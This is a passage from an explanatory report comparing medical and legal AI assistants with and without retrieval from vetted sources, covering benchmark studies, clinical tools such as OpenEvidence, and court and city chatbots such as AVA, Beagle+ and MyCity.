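| In a passage that GPT-4o did not cite | 10.1% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| In none of the passages | 59.3% | 58.1% | 56.4% |

Retrieval helped when the search found a fact and the model cited the passage. Otherwise GPT-4o tended to leave out facts that it had given from memory when it had no passages. Weighting the three changes by their shares gives a rough total:

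(0.306 × 3.1) − (0.101 × 4.4) − (0.593 × 1.7) ≈ −0.5 points.

That is close to the 0.3-point fall that Kim and colleagues measured by averaging over questions. If the middle row's share stayed the same, retrieval would break even when the cited passages covered about 41% of the needed facts, up from 31%. The estimate is crude because the facts that a search finds may differ in other ways from those it misses.

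People who build a closed library accept less complete answers in order to keep out false statements. That would have been a bad choice for GPT-4o in this experiment, since ordinary retrieval made its answers less complete and no more factual.

### A better search and stronger models

Kim and colleagues then tested their improved version, which uses draft answers and a filter, on new material, including 2,374 questions from five public medical tests and 1,278 difficult cases published in JAMA. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each kind of retrieval added or removed, compared with the same model without retrieval.

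| Model | Public tests, ordinary retrieval | Public tests, improved retrieval | JAMA cases, ordinary retrieval | JAMA cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved version beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models in the study. But its advantage over no retrieval shrank as the models got stronger, and disappeared for the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. MedGemma-27B, a model adapted to medicine, behaved much like general models of similar accuracy.

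A strong model has probably already learned most of what textbooks and older papers contain, so retrieved passages add little, and an irrelevant one can still mislead it. Today's best models are well ahead of GPT-5.4, so this kind of retrieval would probably help them even less with established medicine.

The result doesn't extend to everything people ask. Public test questions rarely depend on a guideline that changed last month, a particular hospital's rules or a patient's own records, none of which a model can have learned in training. Kim and colleagues also tested systems that search once for every question. Many current assistants can search several times or decide not to search, which might avoid some of these failures.

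Another of their results suggests a drawback of a narrow library. With the two Llama models, searching only medical reference works or only Wikipedia lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases. Only the full mixture of papers, reference works, guidelines and Wikipedia improved results on every type of question. A collection of official guidance might have done better than the reference works, but it would have been smaller.

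The improved system did well on a more realistic task, suggesting diagnoses from 2,019 dermatology consultation records. With it, Llama-3.1-8B put a documented diagnosis first 10.5 percentage points more often than without retrieval. However, when dermatologists reviewed 40 of the cases, they found that the versions with ordinary retrieval, improved retrieval and no retrieval each missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases. The improved system therefore showed no advantage in avoiding the most serious misses, though 40 cases are too few to rule one out.

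### Medical abstracts compared with Yahoo Answers

If vetting matters, a model should do better with medical papers than with posts by strangers. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues tested this in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), using five open-weight models, ten sets of medical questions and four collections of text: 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, passages from 18 medical textbooks, 112,165 doctors' replies to patients on the website HealthCareMagic, and 1.2 million question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo Answers, where anyone could reply.

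Seven of the question sets required written answers, and five of those came from the public. The table shows the average scores, where a higher score means more overlap with a reference answer.

| Model | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | HealthCareMagic | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.06 | 14.24 | 13.22 | 12.90 | 12.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.22 | 14.66 | 14.14 | 14.44 | 14.19 |
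| Mistral-7B | 13.64 | 14.44 | 13.80 | 14.26 | 14.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.91 | 13.56 | 13.25 | 13.00 | 13.20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.56 | 13.91 | 13.86 | 13.72 | 13.90 |

PubMed ranked first for every model, but only by small margins, and Yahoo Answers beat the textbooks for three of the five models. Most of PubMed's advantage came from BioASQ, a set of questions that experts wrote from PubMed papers. Without BioASQ, the gain for Llama-3.1-8B falls from 1.18 points to 0.41.

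The scoring method, ROUGE-L, is a poor guide to medical accuracy. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even with gaps. If the sequence has *L* words, then

*P* = *L* / words in the answer, *R* = *L* / words in the reference, score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin", the answer "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin" scores 91%, because all five of its words appear in the reference in the same order (*P* is 1 and *R* is 5/6). "Avoid combining these two drugs" scores zero. Differences of less than a point on this scale can't show whether one collection led to more dangerous advice than another.

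The multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, and Yahoo Answers did reasonably well on them too. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 86.4% alone, 86.9% with PubMed, 86.5% with Yahoo Answers and 83.6% with textbooks. The smaller Llama scored 82.8% alone and did worse with every collection.

The study does not show that forum posts are as reliable as medical papers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues think that the models made little use of the passages, and a model that mostly ignores its sources will do about equally well with good and bad ones. Source quality matters more for a model that follows its sources closely, as a closed library requires. The study also used models that are small or old by current standards, and none of its collections consisted of official guidance.

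### Tests in which retrieval helped

Xiong and colleagues (2024), whose work Nourbakhsh and colleagues discuss, reported a much larger benefit. In their tests, retrieval raised accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions by as much as 18%. They used models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which contained less medical knowledge than later models. The larger benefit fits Kim and colleagues' table, where the weakest model gained most.

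The NICE system's gain in faithfulness was larger still, but its library contained the answer to every test question.

These results are compatible with the disappointing ones. Retrieval helps a lot when the library contains an answer the model can't give on its own. It helps little when the model would have answered correctly anyway, and it can make answers less accurate when the search returns text that doesn't contain the answer. A study's average result therefore mostly reflects how many questions of each kind the researchers happened to include.

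### Two opposite results in June 2026

In the summer of 2026, two teams compared general models with tools that draw on medical literature and reached opposite conclusions. Both teams tested OpenEvidence, and one also tested UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer Health. Both tools are for clinicians, and the real-world questions in both studies were too.

The first study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), began as a December 2025 preprint. It used 1,000 questions from two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench, and found that the general models did better than the clinical tools. The referees for *Nature Medicine* were not satisfied, and one objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only grader, and that another OpenAI model was among the winners (*Peer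 Review File*, 2026). The same referee wanted physicians to judge at least some of the answers.

Vishwanath and colleagues responded by replacing the single AI grader with a panel of three. They also added 100 questions that doctors had asked an internal version of GPT at NYU Langone Health, the New York hospital group where the research took place. Twelve US physicians graded the answers to these questions without knowing which system had written them. *Nature Medicine* published the revised study on June 12. Dennstädt gives the scores in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise.

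| System | MedQA (exam questions) | HealthBench (out of 100) | NYU doctors' questions (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Google's free search summaries, which draw on the open web, did about as well as the two specialized tools. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but the safety scores they gave did not differ significantly. OpenEvidence did worse partly because of its writing, which averaged only 2.84 for clarity. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the NYU questions, while the general models declined 1% to 3%.

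Three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* In the resulting preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search turned on. In each comparison, a physician from the relevant specialty saw two unlabeled answers side by side and said which was better.

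For each system, Feng and colleagues calculated

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons.

OpenEvidence's win difference was 25 points for accuracy, 26 for how easy the answer was to verify, 30 for clinical usefulness, 31 for completeness and 39 for source quality. No other system had a clearly positive result on any of these.

OpenEvidence's 25-point lead on accuracy reflects how often graders preferred its answers, not how much more often it was right. When graders compared it with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and called the rest about equal. A grader could consider both answers correct and still find one somewhat more accurate. When Feng and colleagues counted only the cases where one answer was "much better", the lead fell from 25 points to 10.

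### Why the two studies disagree

| | General models ahead | OpenEvidence ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 100 that doctors asked NYU's internal GPT | 620 that doctors asked OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Scoring | Each answer on its own, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| What they scored | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, usefulness, source quality, verifiability, completeness |
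| Companies' role | Clinical tools tested through their websites, without special access | OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the graders |

In each study, the kind of system that did best was the one the doctors had been using when they asked the questions. Doctors may choose a tool according to the question. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education center, says he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If doctors do choose this way, questions sampled from either tool would favor that tool, even if nobody tried to bias the test.

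Palmer reports that the questions to OpenEvidence were far longer than NYU's. That is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues printed. Most are a single sentence, such as one about what size separates a lung nodule from a mass. Length is probably not the main difference between the two sets.

The source of the questions can't fully explain the difference in results either, because both teams also used HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues scored OpenEvidence almost 17 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on HealthBench questions. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came out ahead, with a win difference of 14 points for accuracy against −3 for the same Gemini model. The two teams drew different samples, and OpenEvidence may have changed between the tests. Still, the grading method seems to account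 for much of the reversal. Graders using a checklist give an answer credit for including what the checklist's writers expected, while a specialist comparing two answers can give credit for a point that isn't on any checklist.

It matters less whether a person or an AI does the grading. Feng and colleagues repeated their comparisons with three AI models as judges, and these usually ranked the same system first as the physicians did but ordered the rest differently. GPT-5.5 tended to favor its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the physicians', where 1 is the same order and −1 is the reverse.

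Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 scored −21 points on accuracy overall, but its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and it scored +2 when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence still led by 17 points when its answer was shorter, so length explains much of GPT-5.5's low score but not OpenEvidence's lead.

### Each side's complaints

OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the NYU paper. Its main scientific complaint was that the general models could have been trained on the public tests and their answers. The referees had raised the same concern, which is a good reason to discount the MedQA and HealthBench scores. It doesn't apply to NYU's 100 questions, which were never public. But because those questions are still private, OpenEvidence and UpToDate can't check how the researchers chose them.

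OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the NYU team had asked for access to its system to power a competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the paper's senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, made the narrower point to Palmer that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance." One referee raised a different problem, that the researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but sent them to the general models through a programming interface, and websites can add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The researchers replied that the clinical tools offered no such interface.

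Feng and colleagues' study is open to stronger objections about independence. OpenEvidence had a great deal to gain from the result, and it collected the data. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favored it more than the others did. Its win difference for accuracy was 34 points among account holders and 23 among the rest. But none of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed their analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings so that others can check them.

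OpenEvidence's strongest result, on the quality of sources, is the hardest to interpret. In the main comparison, graders saw only the text of each answer, without its citations, so they must have judged the sources from clues in the wording, such as a mention of a specialist society's guideline. When other graders saw the citations, OpenEvidence's lead grew from 39 to 59 points, but they may also have recognized the product from the citations.

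The studies also provide different evidence about vetted sources. Feng and colleagues gave the general models access to the open web, and OpenEvidence still did better, which gives some support for using a medical collection. But OpenEvidence has also tuned its answers to what doctors want, while the general models got only simple instructions. Neither team tested OpenEvidence without its journals or a general model with them. Patients would also value different things in an answer than cardiologists would, and would probably care more about clarity, where OpenEvidence was weakest.

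### Rates of dangerous advice

The best evidence for the specialized tools comes from *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of harm based on cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. An updated version has 1,100 tasks in ten specialties, with 12,747 expert ratings of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug. The researchers tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that use retrieval, made by OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health.

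According to Palmer, following the clinical tools' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The upper end of the general models' range includes weak models that few people would choose today, so the fairest comparison is probably between the best general model and the worst clinical tool. Even then, the general model's rate is 3.5 percentage points higher.

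More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A collection of guidelines could plausibly help prevent these, because guidelines list the steps a doctor should not skip. But the general models also improved when several of them worked together on a case. This suggests at least part of the clinical tools' advantage could come from extra rounds of checking, which a company can add without licensing journals.

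Like the June studies, NOHARM compared whole products and was written for doctors. UpToDate Expert AI is missing because its owner did not give the researchers the access they wanted. The other companies agreed to take part only after seeing sample cases and the grading method, which makes the test less independent than an unannounced one but more independent than a test run by a company.

### Whether the citations support the answers

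A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist, is irrelevant to the question, or is relevant but doesn't say what the answer claims. Invented sources seem to be a small problem for tools built on retrieval. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, asked OpenEvidence 150 questions and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the cited papers were recent and from influential journals.

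Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the cited papers supported OpenEvidence's claims. Its answers averaged 33 citations each, so a busy doctor is unlikely to check them, and a patient is even less likely to.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the cited passages were relevant. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, and 43.0% of those that Llama cited, contained any fact that a good answer needed. This still does not quite test whether the passages support the sentences that cite them, because a passage might back up an unimportant sentence and count as irrelevant, or contain a needed fact and be attached to the wrong sentence.

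An irrelevant citation is only weak evidence that a statement is false. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were factual, compared with 95.2% when the passage was irrelevant. The model presumably already knew most of these facts and attached a source that looked suitable. The gap was wider for Llama, at 94.0% against 85.3%. Readers checking GPT-4o's claims would often have found a page that didn't help, even though the claim was right.

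Feng and colleagues asked physicians which of two answers was easier to verify. The physicians spent a median of about two minutes reading each pair and making all five ratings, so they could hardly have opened many papers. They also agreed with one another on this question barely more than chance would predict.

Companies have started to check answers themselves. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence now uses an AI system to give answers a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the cited studies. Doximity asks specialists to review a sample of its tool's answers for accuracy and strength of evidence. A letter grade can still mislead, because a well-designed trial may not support the sentence that cites it.

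### When retrieval helps

Retrieval is most likely to improve an answer when the information needed could not have been in the model's training data. A strong model can answer the hiker's question about whether poison ivy is contagious without retrieval. It is less dependable on newly approved drugs, a known weakness that Kim and colleagues mention, and its training data can't include which vaccines a local clinic has in stock this week. A small official library could help more with such questions than millions of research papers.

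The library must also contain the answer in a form that the search can find. When the search finds nothing useful, a strong model will often do better to answer a common question from memory, as the models in Kim and colleagues' improved system did. A system restricted to the library would have to decline to answer.

How the model combines the passages with its own knowledge matters just as much. If it uses the passages to correct and add to what it already knew, it can keep the rest of that knowledge, but users lose the closed library's guarantee that every sentence comes from an approved source. Supporters of official guidance may still prefer to allow only approved sources for drug doses, because a wrong number is worse than a missing one.

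Kim and colleagues recommend comparing every retrieval system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search or the library changes. A library that made a 2024 model more accurate may make its successor less accurate. Retrieval may still be worth having when it doesn't raise accuracy, because it gives people a page to check, but the citations need to improve for that to work. Even in the repaired system, 36.3% of the passages the model cited on a sample of JAMA cases were irrelevant.

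## Whether vetted sources make legal answers more accurate

Unlike a hiker's question about poison ivy, a tenant's question about a deposit has different answers in different places, and those answers can change when legislatures amend the law. An assistant can therefore quote a genuine law correctly and still give a wrong answer if that law applies elsewhere or is out of date.

Legal sources also have a different kind of authority from medical ones. A NICE guideline is an assessment of evidence, so a new clinical trial can show that it was mistaken. A statute, even a bad one, remains the law until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. The authority of a court judgment depends on which court gave it. This ought to strengthen the case for official sources, since many legal questions have one definitive text. But statutes are hard to read, so assistants for the public usually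 draw on plain-language guides, which have to leave things out.

Vetted guides can leave out details that decide a case. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025), a test built partly on state housing statutes, quotes an Alabama law about landlords who retaliate against tenants. A tenant can use the retaliation as a defense against eviction, but if the defense has no merit and the tenant didn't raise it in good faith, the landlord may recover attorney's fees. A short guide might well explain the defense but omit the fees.

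### One deposit question in Los Angeles and London

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, turned 100 legal problems posted on Reddit into short scenarios and put each scenario to three models as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. In one scenario, a landlord still has the deposit 45 days after the lease ended, and the tenant wants to know how long the landlord can keep it.

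California's Civil Code gives a landlord in Los Angeles 21 days after the tenant moves out to return the deposit, minus any deductions, with an itemized statement. This landlord is 24 days late. The model's answer was right, although it cited the wrong subsection.

In London, the law has no equivalent deadline that starts when the tenant leaves. The landlord should have protected the deposit in a government-approved scheme, and has to return the money within 10 days of both sides agreeing on the amount. If the landlord has stopped replying, they may never agree, so the 10 days may never start. The tenant's best next step is to contact the scheme, which has its own process for settling disputes.

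A search by meaning could easily rank the California passage highly for the London tenant, because it is about a landlord, a deposit and a tenant who has moved out. If the assistant retrieves the passage, copies the 21-day deadline exactly and links to the statute, its answer is faithful to a current law. But the tenant now demands the money under a rule that doesn't apply in England and may never contact the scheme. The opposite mistake is just as bad, because a tenant in Los Angeles who reads the English rule might wait for an agreement when the landlord has already broken the law.

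A closed library of English guidance would exclude the California passage. If a British assistant's library also covered Scotland, the software would need to label each passage with the place it covers and find out where the tenant lives. An assistant that searches the open web can take the same two precautions.

When The Open University put six common legal questions to four early chatbots, the chatbots often based their first answers on American law, usually without saying so. LawNow warns people in Alberta that AI tools may give them the law of British Columbia, Ontario or the United States. Curran and colleagues tested models from late 2024 without retrieval and found that the rate of wrong legal summaries differed significantly between the three cities studied. They asked each question ten times, and the models were less likely to be wrong when they kept giving the same answer. Chatbots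 can also make mistakes when the law has changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's accuracy on Indian contract law was 100% on two sets of long-settled questions but 70% on rules that changed in 2018.

If the user hasn't said where they live, the assistant can at least avoid guessing. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. An answer that people "generally have 30 days" to file a claim fails because it names no place, statute or court. A flat refusal to discuss housing law also fails. According to the paper, a better answer explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and where the tenant brings the claim.

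### Checking whether a source applies

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested precautions like these on tenancy law in New South Wales. They kept 300 of their 2,000 questions for the final test. All five versions of their system retrieved legal sources and used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but each version after the first added a safeguard to the one before. Two legal experts graded the answers.

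| Version | Accurate answers | Serious failures | Claims that the citations support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 82.3% | 20.7% | 70.2% |
| Adds checks on place, type of tenancy and topic | 83.0% | 15.7% | 77.8% |
| Builds the answer from selected evidence | 83.7% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| Checks claims against their citations | 83.7% | 8.0% | 91.2% |
| Chooses whether to answer, ask, decline or refer | 84.0% | 5.7% | 92.0% |

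Serious failures include wrong statements of law, sources from the wrong jurisdiction, unsupported deadlines, and answers where the system should have asked for a missing fact. These failures fell from 62 of the 300 answers to 17, while accuracy hardly changed. The first safeguard, which checks whether a source applies, accounts for a third of the drop.

In the first version, 247 answers reached the right conclusion, but only 176 met all of Liang and colleagues' criteria. Scoring only the conclusions would therefore have missed other faults in at least 71 of the 247, such as a citation that didn't support the answer.

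Some of the improvement is nearly automatic, because one of the safeguards checks for unsupported claims, which the measure counts as failures. Liang and colleagues also didn't test a version without retrieval or watch tenants use the system. Still, their results suggest that checking whether a source applies is worth doing even when every document in the library is genuine.

### Assistants built on court and legal-aid pages

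The Alaska Court System's chatbot, AVA, helps people with probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. According to the court system's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the chatbot uses only the court's own web pages and links to them in every answer. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that AVA's makers turned common questions from official materials into question-and-answer pairs and vetted them. AVA also asks for details such as the estate's value before telling people whether they need to go to court.

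The restriction was hard to enforce. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that when the team asked an early version where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, though the state has no law school. The team had planned to finish in three months but took well over a year.

Its first test had 91 questions, such as which form transfers the title of a dead relative's car. Checking the answers by hand took too long, so the team cut the list to 16, according to NBC News, or 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). A short test can miss a lot. If a chatbot gets one question in ten wrong, the chance that it passes 16 random questions is

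0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19%,

compared with less than 0.01% for 91 questions. AVA's short list is tougher than a random one because it includes questions that AVA had previously answered wrongly, but it can still miss errors on other topics.

The court released AVA in January 2026 after scaling back its original goal. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, had hoped to reproduce the help that staff give people, but she told NBC News that the team lacked the confidence to try because answers had been inaccurate and incomplete. None of these accounts includes an accuracy rate. The court says it may let outside organizations audit the answers and publish a report.

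The People's Law School, a legal education charity in British Columbia, has published far more about its chatbot, Beagle+. The chatbot answers from the school's two websites, which volunteer lawyers review. The school's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes a test of seven versions on 42 difficult questions from real people. At least 17 of the questions had no answer on the websites, so the test avoided the main weakness of the NICE study, whose questions all came from its library.

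Three lawyers graded each answer as safe if it was accurate on points that affect someone's rights or next steps, and also judged whether it was useful. The table shows the four versions that had the same search settings and the same temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies.

| Version (late 2023) | Safe | Unsafe or very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, second set of instructions | 35 | 7 | 1 |
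| GPT-4, second set of instructions | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, third set of instructions | 40 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo, third set of instructions | 41 | 1 | 25 |

The first two rows differ only in the model, and the better model gave six more safe answers from the same websites. The third set of instructions told the model to link to its sources and write at an eighth-grade level, which made more answers very valuable without making them safer. Differences of one or two answers may be due to chance, since the school tested only 42 questions. It also didn't test the models without the websites, so the results show that a closed library can work well but not how much the library contributed.

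Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that Beagle+ was 70% accurate with GPT-3.5, 90% with GPT-4 and eventually 99%. The 70% doesn't match the published test, in which 83% of GPT-3.5's answers were safe, so these percentages probably measure something else. Thomson Reuters says the 99% applies to "legal conversations", which presumably include many easy questions. People's Law School still has unusually good evidence about everyday use, because its lawyers had reviewed every conversation by the time it published *Beagle+ is generating attention*. Developers caught Beagle+ repeating the common misconception that private car sales are always final.

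People's Law School's *Beagle+* now lists GPT-5.4 as the model, so the test results are out of date. Cyberjustice Laboratory says the system costs less than $200 a month to run, but that figure almost certainly excludes the lawyers' time.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in the fall of 2023 to help business owners check city rules. It drew on the city's own pages but gave advice that would have led businesses to break the law. When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, it said employers could take a cut of workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

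When reporters asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, the city's chatbot said no. Quartz found the correct rule on the city's own website, which said this kind of discrimination had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The reports don't establish whether the search missed the page, the page wasn't in the index or the model ignored it, but stricter vetting of sources would not have fixed any of these problems.

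Like The Guardian's examples from AI Overviews, these don't show how often the chatbot was wrong. But several of the questions were basic, and owners had reason to trust a chatbot on an official website.

The city kept the chatbot online but told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, even though the tool existed to explain the rules. The city also improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had taken it down by February 4. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

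The People's Law School tested Beagle+ on difficult questions before launch and had lawyers read the conversations afterward. This testing and review may explain more of the difference between the two chatbots than the quality of their sources does.

General assistants that search the web also make mistakes on the public's questions. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes a test of six tools on 40 questions about law, money, health, travel and consumer rights. Their overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, according to TechRound. The scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, and cover much more than law, so they can't be compared with the results for Beagle+.

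### Stanford's test of tools for lawyers

The best-known study of legal AI is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling research tools to lawyers and promising that retrieval would avoid invented answers or citations. The Stanford-led team wrote 202 questions, registered them publicly before the test, and graded the answers by hand.

They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that didn't support the claim or didn't apply to the question. By this definition, the 21-day answer given to the London tenant is a hallucination even though the California statute is real. LexisNexis used a narrower meaning when it advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and the claim was defensible only if it meant that the links led to real documents.

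| Tool (spring 2024) | Main sources | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes and guidance | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes and regulations | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Guides by the company's lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working from memory. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI, the closest of the three to a closed library of plain guidance, avoided many errors by not giving a full answer, but it hallucinated almost as often as it answered accurately. Its library was too narrow for these questions, and the model also misread the guides. For example, it suggested that courts could accept a dying person's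 statement as evidence in any kind of case, when the federal rule limits this to homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

Depending on the tool, sources that didn't apply contributed to between 23% and 38% of hallucinations. The tools' answers also mixed up the ranks of courts. One answer from Westlaw's tool said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law.

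These products have changed since 2024, and the rates should not be taken as current.

### Newer tests of legal research

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products with ChatGPT, which could search the open web. On 200 questions from American law firms, ChatGPT was accurate 80% of the time and the legal products 78% to 81%. The legal products scored 6 points higher for citing relevant and valid sources. ChatGPT scored higher on sources only when a question needed the latest information.

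This suggests that a specialized database helps lawyers check an answer more than it helps the model get it right. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing from the benchmark. Vendors could also withdraw before publication. The questions specified which jurisdiction to search, which removed the difficulty the London tenant faced. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, although ChatGPT's was no lower.

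Searching matters a great deal even for strong models. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models with tools for searching the web and a database of court opinions. Practicing attorneys wrote the 413 questions. An answer passed only if it met every criterion, typically about nine, and all its citations checked out.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 42.9% of the questions with the tools and 8.7% without them. The answers were better than the pass rate suggests, because an answer had to meet every criterion to pass. An answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of nine criteria would meet all nine only 39% of the time, if the chances were independent. With partial credit, the model scored 85.4% with the tools and 63.0% without them.

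That is a much larger benefit than Kim and colleagues found in medicine. Some of the benefit comes from the grading, which requires citations that a model can't look up without tools. Even so, lawyers need the exact text of a rule and the cases that interpret it, which a model is less likely to remember than the usual treatment for a common disease. The result supports looking up the law, but not restricting an assistant to approved sources, because these models could search the whole web.

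An official summary may also be incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The reference answers came from a compilation that US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months preparing. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. STARA, a Stanford research tool that keeps each provision with its definitions and cross-references, scored 83%.

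When the researchers checked STARA's apparent errors, they found 135 correct answers that the government's attorneys had missed, which raised its accuracy to 92%. The same checking might also have raised the commercial tools' accuracy, but the researchers did it in full only for STARA. Many of the provisions the attorneys missed let a state waive repayment of overpaid benefits. An assistant limited to the official compilation could have told people that they had to repay money when their state allowed a waiver. STARA also missed some rules, because it searched only statutes and some states put the relevant rule in a regulation.

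### Which findings carry over to the public

The error rates in the professional tests don't apply directly to consumer questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, including ones on which American courts disagree, while many tenants only need to know a deadline. An assistant might answer questions about deadlines more accurately.

Other differences make the public's questions harder to answer. A lawyer usually knows which state's law applies and what the legal issue is called. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which tests searches of Canadian case law, found that its basic search systems ranked relevant passages better when questions were written in a legal expert's style than in a layperson's. The gap narrowed when a model drafted an answer in legal language before the search. Family law, which many people face without a lawyer, was the hardest area for Drozdov and colleagues'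 models, with an average pass rate of 14.9%.

Consumer tools do make the same kinds of error as the professional tools. MyCity contradicted the city's own website, much as the professional tools contradicted their sources, and GOV.UK Chat has also missed exceptions. Members of the public are less likely than lawyers to notice these errors. A lawyer who opens a citation can see that a case comes from the wrong court. AVA's users can open the court's page and check which form to file, but if the page leaves out an exception, they will probably never learn of it.

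Legal databases' advantage in citing sources matters less to a tenant than to a lawyer preparing a court filing. A tenant would gain more from an assistant that asks where the property is before searching, whichever sources it uses.

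## Questions the vetted sources do not answer

Most clinical guidelines are written for clinicians and cover the treatment of one disease. Patients may have several diseases, live outside the country a guideline covers, or want to know what a treatment will cost them. Legal guides have gaps too. At least 17 of the 42 real questions used to test Beagle+ had no answer on the People's Law School's websites. An assistant limited to vetted sources will keep getting questions like these, and its makers have to decide how it should respond.

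### Several conditions at once

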